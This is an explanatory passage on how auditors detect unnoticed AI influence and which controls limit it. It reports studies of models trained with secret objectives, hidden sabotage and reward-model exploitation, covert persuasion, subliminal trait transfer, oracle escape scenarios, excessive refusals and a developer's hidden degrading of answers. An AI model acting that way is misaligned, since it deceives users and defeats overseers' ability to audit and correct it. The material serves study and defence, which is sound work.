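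## How to find influence that nobody notices

When people can't say how advice affected them, someone else has to look for the effect. An auditor can read the conversations, compare the decisions of people who received different advice, or examine the model that gave the advice.

### Reading the conversations

A language model can read far more conversations than a company's staff could. Researchers call the model a judge when it reads a question and an answer and decides whether the answer manipulates the user.

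In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested judges on ten kinds of "hidden intention", a covert agenda in an answer that can steer the user. Two resemble advertising and propaganda. Four work through tone, using a false air of expertise, an invented consensus, emotional pressure or deliberate vagueness. The other four are flattering agreement with the user's beliefs, confident falsehoods, insecure computer code and excessive refusals.

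The researchers first checked that existing models produce such answers. For each kind, they gave three models five prompts likely to produce it, and human readers found at least one example from every model. This shows that the behaviour exists, but not how common it is.

To test the judges, the researchers needed answers whose status they already knew. They had two small models answer 4,000 prompts, with a hidden intention in half of the answers. Each judge worked once with a description of the intention to look for and once with only a general request to spot manipulation. The table shows how many hidden intentions four of the judges missed, and how many harmless answers they flagged:

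| Judge | Missed, with description | Missed, without | Harmless answers flagged, with description | Harmless answers flagged, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 20% | 10% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 27% | 11% | 10% |
| o3 | 22% | 52% | 10% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% | 2% | 15% | 66% |

If a judge guessed at random, its two error rates would add up to 100 per cent. For these four, the total is between 22 and 32 per cent with a description, and between 37 and 68 per cent without one. Some of the extra flags may be correct, because an answer can contain a second hidden intention that the researchers didn't record, but that doesn't explain why o3 missed more than half of the intentions they did record.

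The judges did worse when given all ten descriptions at once than when told which one applied. With all ten, GPT-4.1 missed only 9 per cent of the hidden intentions but flagged 29 per cent of the harmless answers. The interface that Smith and colleagues built to expose a harmful assistant also used a list of 17 known tactics, but an auditor looking for a new kind of influence has no such list.

Hidden intentions are probably much rarer in real use than in this test. If one answer in 100 contained one, only about 8 per cent of GPT-4.1's flags would be correct with a description, and 4 per cent without. A company could send flagged answers to a slower judge, as Anthropic does with dangerous requests, but this may not help, because the judges that reasoned at length before deciding were no better overall. Srivastav and colleagues could read the reasoning of one such judge, which often explained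 away manipulative answers as harmless.

These were easy cases, because the researchers made each intention obvious and confined it to a single answer. The agents in the farming trial, by contrast, argued honestly for sound methods, so a judge would have found little to object to. The two-point lean between accounting programs appears only across many answers.

### Comparing what people decide

Nobody can observe what a particular person would have decided with a different adviser. But researchers can randomly assign people to different versions of an assistant, as in the farming trial, so that the groups are much alike apart from the version they used. Comparing the groups' decisions can then reveal the assistant's influence, even if every conversation looks innocent.

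Researchers can also randomise what the assistant promotes. If a bookshop's assistant recommends a bestseller and most customers buy it, they may have followed the advice or simply wanted the book. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) removed this uncertainty in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* by choosing the promoted books at random. Their 2,012 participants, all frequent e-book readers, each picked one book from a real catalogue to receive afterwards. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

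Among people who used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent picked a sponsored book, which chance could explain. Among those who used an assistant instructed to persuade them, 61.2 per cent did, but only 22 per cent reported any bias. When the researchers also told the assistant to hide its persuasion, 40.7 per cent picked a sponsored book and 15 per cent reported bias. Hiding the persuasion made it weaker and harder for people to notice, but comparing how often each group picked sponsored books still revealed it easily.

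With this design, researchers also don't have to decide what neutral advice would look like, because the random choice of books supplies the baseline. But it works only for influence that the researchers control. To find a bias that arose on its own, an auditor has to compare people who use the assistant with people who use a different one or none.

### How many people a comparison needs

The smaller the effect, the more people an auditor needs. Suppose half of one group chooses program A and the auditor wants to know whether the share in another group is different. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, the number of people needed in each group is about

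n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The figure 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84 from wanting an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a shift from 50 to 51 per cent, this gives

7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2499) / 0.0001 ≈ 39,200.

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people:

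| Shift from 50% | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 385 |
| 5 points | 1,560 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 39,200 |

A test with a few dozen people can detect an effect of 70 percentage points, about the size of the one in the farming trial. For a shift from 15 to 85 per cent, the formula gives only about four people in each group, which is too few for its approximations to be reliable.

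These figures are for shifts in what people do. If an assistant recommends program A one percentage point too often and only a fifth of its users follow the advice, users' decisions shift by 0.2 points. Detecting that would take 25 times as many people as detecting a one-point shift, or about 980,000 in each group. Counting the assistant's recommendations is much easier. An auditor could ask it the question about 20,000 times, without any participants, and check whether the share of answers recommending program A differs from half. The auditor would have to vary the wording, since small changes in phrasing can change an answer. This would show whether the assistant favors one program, but not whether anyone acts on its advice.

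### What else a comparison needs

The auditor must choose the outcome in advance, so a trial about accounting software won't reveal that the same assistant makes people less willing to see a doctor. An auditor could test many outcomes, but if the assistant affects none of the 100 tested, about five will still look significant by chance at the 5 per cent threshold. A common remedy is to divide that threshold by the number of outcomes. Detecting a one-point shift then takes about 93,000 people in each group instead of 39,200.

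The comparison group must also be free of the influence the auditor is trying to measure. This is easy to arrange for a new assistant but hard for one with a billion users, because people who have never opened it may still work with colleagues who rely on it and read articles it helped write. If the assistant has already moved everyone's opinion by five points, comparing users with non-users will show only any extra effect of direct use.

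Consent is another problem for studies of hidden influence. In the field experiment that *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines, 34 AI-run accounts posted more than 1,500 comments in an online community over four months. They inferred users' age, gender, ethnicity and politics to tailor their replies, and the users hadn't agreed to any of it. By the time moderators and users objected, the experiment was over. It is hard to defend a study that harms people in this way on the grounds that it measures such harm.

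Telling people about the influence at the start may reduce it. Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the assistant would promote some books, and labelled those books as sponsored. In that group 55.5 per cent still picked a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 per cent without the warning, a difference that chance could explain. The other participants learned about the sponsored books only afterwards. Everyone could keep their book or exchange it for a dollar, and they made this choice twice, before and after the researchers explained the whole experiment. Among those who had used a persuasive assistant, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points after the explanation. Most of those who had kept it the first time did so again, so few seem to have minded the influence enough to give up the book. The stakes were low, and people might react differently if an assistant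 had steered a medical decision.

Finally, an auditor needs access to the system that people actually use. Outsiders can usually question a company's model, but they can't assign its customers to different versions, and they may not see the instructions that a shop or an employer has added. The company can do both, so it can run by far the best comparisons, but it may also have the most to lose from publishing them.

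### Examining the model

A lean must come from the model or its instructions, so an auditor can also look for it there before the model advises anyone. In 2025 Marks and others at Anthropic tested this by giving a model a secret objective and challenging four teams to find it. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the scores given by a reward model, a program that rates an assistant's answers during training, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

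One symptom of the model's secret objective was a habit of recommending bottled water too often. A user who received that advice once would have had no reason to suspect anything. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how an AI investigator found the habit by reading the model's internal calculations, then confirmed it by questioning the model. The investigator identified the objective in 13 per cent of attempts when working alone, and 42 per cent when the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings. It needed tools for reading the model's calculations and for searching its training data. The researchers had developed the investigator on this same exercise, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

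Testing a method on one model doesn't show how well it works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to admit to it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was steering conversations so that users became emotionally attached. An AI investigator then examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and an attempt counted as successful if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58 per cent of the time with the best extra tool, which prompts the model in many different ways and collects the results.

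The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour into the model. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51 per cent for the easiest group of models and 22 per cent for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Some tools made matters worse. When the researchers adjusted a model's calculations to make it more honest, it often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them.

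People can make up for some of these weaknesses. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which an AI auditor held about 2,100 conversations with five models. Three of the models had learned to sabotage the company's work but not to hide it. The auditor's report and average scores exposed only one of them. A researcher who read the most suspicious conversations identified all three within two hours, without accusing either of the other two.

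The evidence against the two that the AI auditor missed was plain in individual conversations but disappeared in the averages. The accounting lean is visible only in the average, where it is clear. An auditor who studies only the averages, or only the worst cases, will miss one of these two kinds of behaviour.

Another approach is to make the model describe itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of one model, each with a known habit. They then trained a small set of extra weights that made each copy report its habit, and attached those weights to models whose habits were unknown. On the 56 models from *AuditBench*, an investigator with this tool succeeded 59 per cent of the time. Shenoy and colleagues put the next best method at 53 per cent, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58 per cent for their best tool, so the advantage may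 be very small. On a replica of the model from 2025, the tool revealed 16 of 52 implanted behaviours but never the objective that linked them.

The tool can also produce false reports. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that it missed some hidden behaviours and consistently reported wrong ones in their place. Their own version detected all seven behaviours they tested and made about half as many false reports, but it requires the data used for the model's last stage of training, which outsiders rarely have.

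All these tests used behaviours that researchers had put into a model on purpose, usually through brief extra training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the results carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. An experiment by Shenoy and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. When they trained their tool first and then added a behaviour to the model, the model disclosed it in 22 to 26 per cent of answers. When the behaviour was already part of the original model, the figure was 8 to 10 per cent. A natural lean is much more like the second case, and it may also be far weaker than the behaviours in these experiments.

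### Why reading the training data is not enough

Searching the training data helped to expose the secret objective, but experiments on "subliminal learning" show that an auditor could read all of a model's data and still miss a lean. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, describe how Cloud and others gave one model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model, built from the same original, on those numbers, and it came to prefer owls too.

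The researchers had first filtered the numbers, removing 23 to 38 per cent for breaking the required format, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). An auditor who read every remaining line would have found only numbers, with no mention of owls. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports the same effect in ordinary prose. Models trained on another model's faithful paraphrases picked up its preference for dolphins, even when the text contradicted that preference.

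The effect may be too fragile to matter much in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of the small added set that is often trained to save computing. It also usually weakened or vanished when the standing instructions changed. One model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers with the instructions used in training and in 13 per cent without them, compared with 9 per cent before training. The evidence so far comes mainly from pairs of models with the same origin. But developers do train new models on the output of related ones, and even a fragile effect shows that clean-looking data doesn't guarantee an unbiased model.

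Egan and colleagues suggest examining how training changes a model's weights instead. They train copies of one model on several sets of data from the same source and look for a change that all the copies share. A trait of the source should appear in every set, while skills vary between sets. This method recovered the animal preferences without anyone specifying what to look for. The calculation always produces some shared change, even when there is no trait, so a person still has to work out what the change means.

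### What each method can reach

The methods differ in which of the four kinds of unnoticed influence they can find:

| Why people don't notice | Reading conversations | Comparing decisions | Examining the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't realise that they have changed their minds | Can reveal slanted answers, but not the change | Can reveal the change, given an unaffected group | Can reveal a lean, but not the change |
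| They think they reached the view alone | Can trace their arguments to the assistant | Can measure the average effect | Can't show where a person's view came from |
| They don't know how the advice is biased | Works best for known tactics | Can reveal the effect, but not the aim | Can sometimes reveal the aim |
| No single conversation reveals the lean | Can't reveal it one conversation at a time | Can reveal it with enough people or answers | Untested for small natural leans |

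Comparing decisions detects the widest range of influence, but only for outcomes that somebody thought to measure. Examining the model can suggest what to measure, as in the bottled water example, and a comparison can then establish whether the model's bias affects anyone. Reading conversations is most useful once an auditor knows what to look for.

None of these methods can identify the firms that bought program A because of a two-point lean, since a comparison gives only an average. Nor can they measure a slow change of opinion that has already reached everyone. If every assistant had favoured the tram line for years, no unaffected group would remain for comparison. Old opinion surveys might show that people once thought differently, but an auditor couldn't separate the assistants' influence from everything else that had happened since.

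## Controls that limit influence and keep the advice useful

Audits will miss some influence, and so will many people who receive the advice. So it makes sense to limit how far an assistant can steer someone's judgement even when nobody has noticed a problem. Every such limit makes the advice less useful in some way.

### Answers that people can check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to test. If an assistant claims that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone with a calculator can check it, whether the assistant is honest, biased or malicious. Similarly, a formal proof divides an argument into steps so small that a simple program can check each one. People then have to trust the program and their own statement of the theorem, but not the assistant.

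An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) treats reliable oracles for single fields, such as mathematics, as a step towards safe general ones. It also warns that a larger AI system might exploit faults in such a tool to manipulate the person using it. A checking program therefore has to be simple and well tested.

When a request has several correct answers, an assistant's choice among them can be biased even if it passes every check. Suppose someone asks for a flight under £300 and 12 flights qualify. Checking the fare confirms that the suggested flight is cheap enough, but not that the assistant had a good reason to pick that airline. Asking for the cheapest flight that lands before noon leaves much less room for bias, because the user can check the answer against a full list of fares.

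Judgement calls have no such list. The analysts in the farming trial, for example, could not have used any program to decide what to measure, because that depends on what the cooperative wants.

A calculation can still show whether a judgement call matters. The trial had four choices of method with two options each, so there were 2⁴ = 16 possible analyses. An analyst could have the agent run all 16 and a colleague check the code. If the programme passes the threshold in 15 of them, the agent's leanings hardly matter. If it passes in eight, the analyst can tell the cooperative that the recommendation depends on the method. This takes little computing, and 16 numbers are quicker to read than 16 arguments. But ten such choices would produce 1,024 analyses, and they would still omit any choice nobody had thought of.

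### Limiting the possible answers

When people can't check an AI's answers, they can restrict which answers it may give. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which has to choose from a list of answers that people believe are safe. They assume, as a worst case, that the system is extremely intelligent and that at least one possible message would get its operators to release it. The system can't send that message unless it is on the list.

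One yes-or-no answer allows two messages, and each further answer doubles the number. A series of k answers can therefore select among at most 2ᵏ messages:

| What the assistant may send | Equivalent yes-or-no answers | Possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| A choice between two treatments | 1 | 2 |
| A choice from 32 suppliers | 5 | 32 |
| One yes or no a day for 30 days | 30 | About a billion |
| 200 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | About 2,660 | 10⁸⁰⁰ |

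Most of the messages in the last row would be nonsense, but the sensible ones include more arguments than anyone could review in advance. By contrast, people can review 32 suppliers. Suppose a firm has rejected every unsuitable supplier, and those left would each save it between £10,000 and £50,000 a year. The assistant can then cost the firm at most £40,000 a year in lost savings, however clever or hostile it is.

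This protection weakens with repeated use. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine people who trust any message of up to five yes-or-no answers but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half would be one of 32 trusted messages, but nobody would have approved the 1,024 combinations, and one of these might be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend checking the first half before asking for the second. They also want the system's reward to depend only on its current answer, so that it gains nothing by spreading a plan over several answers.

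Limiting an assistant to a short list of answers also doesn't stop it from favouring one option. It can recommend accounting program A with a single yes-or-no answer, and it can do so 52 per cent of the time or every time. The limit does stop it from arguing for its choice. When the agent opposed the analysts' stated view, they switched in 60 per cent of cases, but they had heard its reasons. A bare answer might have moved fewer of them.

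But reasons also help people find mistakes. A doctor who sees only the word "operate" can't tell that the assistant has overlooked an allergy. One compromise is to let the assistant choose among explanations that people have written. Picking one of 16 approved leaflets takes only four yes-or-no answers, and the patient gets a full explanation, though it isn't specific to her case. Valuable questions with such short answers are also hard to find. *Contest*, an online appeal for questions suited to these designs, offered $1,000 for good ones.

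### Hearing the case for each option

People who want reasons can ask an assistant to set out the case for each option, under the same headings and in random order, without recommending any of them. With two options, this roughly doubles the reading. The same model also writes every case, and may write one better than another. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were most persuasive when they defended positions they already favoured.

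When two AI advisers debate by defending different answers, each has a reason to look for flaws in the other's case. A person or a weaker AI then decides which answer is right. Irving and others proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the mixed results of early debate experiments. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text they couldn't fully read. In 2023, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. By 2024, researchers had found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in that situation, but did not consistently help when the judge had the same information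 as the debaters.

Carro and colleagues then tested people on little-known developments in science and technology. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate about them and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. People in another group could question a single adviser that defended one of the two statements. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that chance could easily explain.

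This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that debate is much better than one adviser. The debate group began ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. It finished about nine points higher than the other group, but with roughly 100 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance. The single adviser also had to defend the false statement half the time, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that forcing an adviser to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse can make the comparison unfair. An honest adviser free to choose its side might do better. The comparison is still relevant to advisers like the one in the farming trial, whose side was decided by a coin toss.

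Several readers can judge more accurately than one. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts, giving more weight to confident people, the groups were right 65.3 per cent of the time after the debate, up from 45.8 per cent before it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. An AI judge would save people the reading, but is riskier. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller Google model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

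### When the better debater wins

A debate protects people only if the better argument usually wins. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories, in which one AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy, and which side used it varied.

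The devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the device changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. Only 30 per cent of readers identified the side using the device. Those readers chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the rest.

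Speaking order mattered more. Readers were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. This bias is easier to deal with because a developer can randomise the order or have both advisers write before either sees the other's argument. Carro and colleagues used simultaneous turns and showed the arguments in both orders. Randomising the order stops one side from benefiting every time, though it doesn't make each reader's verdict more accurate.

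Readers who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who gave other reasons. Careful readers may be better both at finding such evidence and at reaching the right verdict, but asking people to name the evidence behind their decision takes little effort and is worth testing.

### When the advisers share a lean

Two advisers can contradict each other and still share assumptions that neither mentions. If both assume that a patient needs treatment, they may argue about surgery versus tablets without suggesting that she wait. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They disagreed because the researchers gave them opposite statements, and the debate could reveal only what was in dispute.

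Choosing advisers from different companies helps less than one might expect, because AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The rate expected by chance is one third, according to *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026). Larger and more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

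A majority vote among models doesn't remove a mistake they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but a user would have had no way to tell which one to believe.

The formula for the average lean of several models shows how much protection is lost. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Google's Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If leans were equally correlated, the typical average lean of three models would be

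√[0.77 + (1 − 0.77)/3] = 0.92

times the lean of one model, so consulting all three would remove only 8 per cent of it. For human forecasters, the usual correlation is between 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.2, consulting three people would remove 32 per cent. Forecasting errors aren't the same as preferences between sound options, so these figures are only a rough guide. They suggest that a human colleague is a more valuable second opinion than another assistant, unless the colleague has just consulted the same one.

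### Less personal information

Without information that a user is lonely, an assistant can't tailor its advice to that loneliness. Developers can limit what the assistant stores between conversations, and users can start a new conversation for each important decision and leave out irrelevant details. These measures also protect users' privacy.

Limiting what an assistant knows about its users doesn't remove most of the danger, because it can influence people without knowing much about them. The harmful assistant that Smith and colleagues tested had no personal profile of its users. When users received no warnings, their beliefs still moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 in the direction the assistant was pushing. The rhetorical devices in the detective debates weren't personalised either.

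Withholding information also makes advice worse. An assistant that doesn't know about a patient's kidney disease may suggest the wrong drug, and a person who has to explain their circumstances every day may stop bothering. The useful distinction is between facts that affect which option is better, such as kidney disease, and facts that mainly affect how easy the person is to persuade, which usually include a tendency to feel guilty. Some facts do both. A fear of operations is a good reason to prefer tablets, but an assistant could also mention operations to steer the person towards tablets.

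In November 2025, Skladany proposed in the magazine *Noema* that developers keep data on human weaknesses out of training. This might remove research on which appeals work on which kinds of people, but probably not general skill at persuasion, which a model can learn from almost any text. The filter could also leave an assistant knowing too little about addiction or fraud to help people escape them as well. And the agents in the farming trial steered experts without exploiting any weakness.

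### Fewer reasons to steer people

Developers can also change what they reward. An assistant trained with rewards for keeping people in conversation may learn to do so whether or not the conversation helps them. Rewarding users' immediate approval is a milder version of the same mistake because, as Liu and colleagues note, people often prefer flattering or persuasive answers to accurate ones.

A better reward would depend on how the advice turned out. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a way to do this for a system that picks promising research projects. The sponsor funds the system's choice and another project drawn at random from the list, then rewards the system according to how much better its choice did. This requires paying for a second project and waiting for the results, so product teams that want to improve an assistant every week will find users' ratings far more convenient.

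*Underspecification of Oracle AI* explains that rewarding an oracle for accuracy can give it an incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions. For example, if it forecasts that a share price will fall, investors who trust it may sell and drive the price down.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's "counterfactual" oracle removes this motive. Occasionally the software hides an answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and scores the answer automatically. Whenever people do see an answer, the oracle gets no score. Its reward is

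R = I × S,

where S measures accuracy, and I is 1 if the answer stayed hidden and 0 if people read it. The oracle can't gain anything by influencing its readers, because it earns nothing when it has any.

They tested the idea on 26 fictional companies whose profits rose when someone published a favourable forecast. A company that would have made a profit of 6 made

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8

if people read a forecast of 6. The oracle learned to predict the hidden cases almost perfectly, but its published forecasts were still wrong, because they described what would have happened if nobody had read them. For some purposes this is an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that when people ask about future dangers, they want to act on the prediction and prevent it from coming true.

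The design works only for questions whose answers can be checked against later events. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that someone who asks whether a medical treatment will work must test it in the hidden cases, or the oracle has no incentive to answer well. An answer about which of two sound treatments a patient should prefer can't be checked this way. Changing the reward also doesn't remove a bias that a model has already learned from its training text.

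### Warnings and first opinions

Unlike the controls described so far, warnings depend on what people notice, and their results have been mixed. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, in *Can AI persuade us?*, describe a "recognition-behaviour gap", in which people know that AI-written content may mislead them but still trust it because it is fluent and confident. Smith and colleagues cite older research on conflicts of interest in which disclosure made some people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

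Smith and colleagues built DISARM, an interface that gives users much more detail than a general warning. After the assistant's third reply, it shows a notice that the assistant may be manipulative. Tags under later replies identify the kind of pressure, and users can click to see the exact phrase, how it may be working and what hidden aim it may serve. With these disclosures, the average change in belief was only 3.3 points. The interface didn't tell users how to respond, and they offered no resistance in 40.5 per cent of their messages. When they did object, they usually disputed the advice and rarely questioned the assistant's motives.

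In early interviews, people read the short tags but rarely used a panel that listed every tactic in detail, because it was too much to take in during a conversation. Smith and colleagues therefore removed the panel from the final version.

DISARM is hard to use with ordinary assistants mainly because it doesn't detect manipulation by itself. The experimental assistant planned its tactic before each reply, and the interface displayed that plan. A real assistant would give the interface no plan to display if it were hiding its aim or if its bias were accidental. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, a language model's labels barely agreed with those of two human readers, scoring at most 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two readers agreed with each other only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49.

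Warnings can also put people off good advice. A tool that flagged honest assistants by mistake could make people reject help they needed. In the DISARM experiment, people in both groups trusted AI assistants in general less once they learned what the assistant had been doing.

People can write down their view before asking for advice, which takes a minute and needs no detector. This won't necessarily stop the influence, as the analysts who abandoned their stated preferences showed, but it gives people an accurate record of what they thought. If their view changes, they can look for the fact or argument that changed it. If they can't find one, they have a reason to wait before acting. The method is less useful for people who don't yet have a view, and they may be the easiest to influence.

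### Keeping the conversation away from the decision

Organisations can also separate the people who talk to an AI from the people who decide what to do about it. An AI company might let only a few staff converse with a newly trained model, working in pairs for limited periods, with no power to release the model or change its permissions. The executives who decide on the release would see test results and answers to fixed questions, but would never talk to the model. A model that influenced the testers would still have no direct way to influence the executives.

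A smaller firm could do something similar when choosing a supplier. One employee consults the assistant and fills in a form with prices, delivery times and contract terms. A manager who hasn't read the conversation then chooses the supplier.

This fails if the employee passes on the assistant's arguments along with the facts. A manager who read the analysts' reports in the farming trial would have read many of the agent's arguments in the analysts' words. The form therefore has to restrict what the employee can pass on, so the limit on possible answers applies again. A form with ten yes-or-no boxes allows at most 1,024 different reports, and the manager can't ask the assistant to clarify anything in them.

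The arrangement is also slow, and it keeps decision-makers from learning first-hand how the system behaves. Researchers can't yet test it against an AI far more persuasive than any person. They could train a strong model to steer a weaker one that stands in for the human staff, but a trick that fools the weaker model might not work on people. The extra work is rarely worthwhile for an ordinary purchase, but it is much easier to justify for the release of a powerful new model, which may be impossible to reverse.

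### A patient with two sound options

Suppose a woman can treat a condition with an operation, which relieves symptoms in 80 of 100 patients, or with tablets, which relieve them in 70. These invented figures help separate what she can check from what she has to decide.

Before opening an assistant, she writes down what matters to her. If complete relief is worth 100 points, she would give up 15 points to avoid the operation and 3 to avoid daily tablets. The two options then score

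operation: 0.80 × 100 − 15 = 65

tablets: 0.70 × 100 − 3 = 67.

The operation is better for her only if her dislike of it exceeds her dislike of the tablets by less than 10 points. The difference is now 12, so the tablets are slightly better.

She starts a new conversation and tells the assistant her age, diagnosis and other medicines, but not her fear of anaesthetics. She asks for the success rates and the studies they come from, so that her doctor or pharmacist can check them. She also asks for the case for each treatment under the same four headings: benefits, side effects, recovery, and what happens if it fails. She flips a coin to decide which treatment comes first. This takes more reading than a recommendation would, but she still gets explanations and can ask about anything she doesn't understand.

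Restricting the assistant to the word "operation" or "tablets" would be a poor choice here, because it would remove the explanations without changing which treatment the assistant favours. Handing the conversation to a relative would prevent her from asking her own questions. A second assistant told to argue against the first may be worth the time if she is leaning towards the operation, because she can stop taking tablets but can't undo surgery.

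The 12 points are where she is most open to influence. An assistant could reduce them to 9 with a reassuring but entirely true description of the operating theatre, which would put the operation ahead. She can see the change in her notes and ask what caused it. Learning that she would spend one night in hospital instead of a week would be a good reason to change her mind. If she can't name anything new, she can put the decision off for a few days and talk to someone who has had the operation.

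If the assistant never mentions a third option, such as waiting to see whether the symptoms improve, she won't find it in her notes or under the four headings. Her doctor would normally raise it, but the doctor may use the same assistant. She should ask what would happen if she did nothing before either of them consults the assistant.

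## Hidden safeguards and the rules against hidden influence

The patient's precautions assume that her assistant is at least meant to answer as well as it can. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model with a safeguard that deliberately weakened some of its answers, and users could not see when this happened.

### From launch to apology

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it promised to tell users whenever a request went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This would happen to requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to suspected "distillation", which means using one model's answers to train another. The announcement did not mention a further restriction, which Understanding AI found on page 13 of the system card, the long document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards.

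This restriction applied to requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large language models or designing specialised chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user, for instance by altering the request or adjusting the model's internal calculations. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied the paragraph about this restriction onto his blog.

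These percentages make the restriction look negligible, but for the organisations concerned it may not have been. If they sent an average amount of traffic, the limit affected at least

0.03 / 0.1 = 30 per cent

of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, it affected at least 3 per cent.

Researchers objected within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it supported the claim that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried to do the same.

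Late on 10 June, Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible but kept the restriction itself. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it promised that flagged requests would go visibly to Opus 4.8 and that software using the model would receive a reason for each refusal. It also apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". On 11 June it rewrote the relevant paragraph of its *System Card* (2026) and noted the change at the front. A day later it suspended all access to Fable 5 because of US export controls, so the visible version had barely taken effect.

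Press accounts of the episode conflict. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that Fable 5 had quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model and that Anthropic had not documented this. The system card contradicts both claims. The rerouting of cybersecurity and biology requests was visible from the start. The hidden limit did not reroute requests, and Anthropic had disclosed it, though only in a 319-page document. The confusion is understandable because the launch announcement omitted the limit and the revised card no longer contains the paragraph that disclosed it.

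### The case for hiding a limit

Anthropic said it worried that other developers would use Claude to build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but a contract does little to stop people who are willing to break it. The review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* on the forum LessWrong accepts that the company had legitimate reasons for the restriction, even if some of them were commercial, but calls hiding it a serious mistake.

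The argument for hiding it goes as follows:

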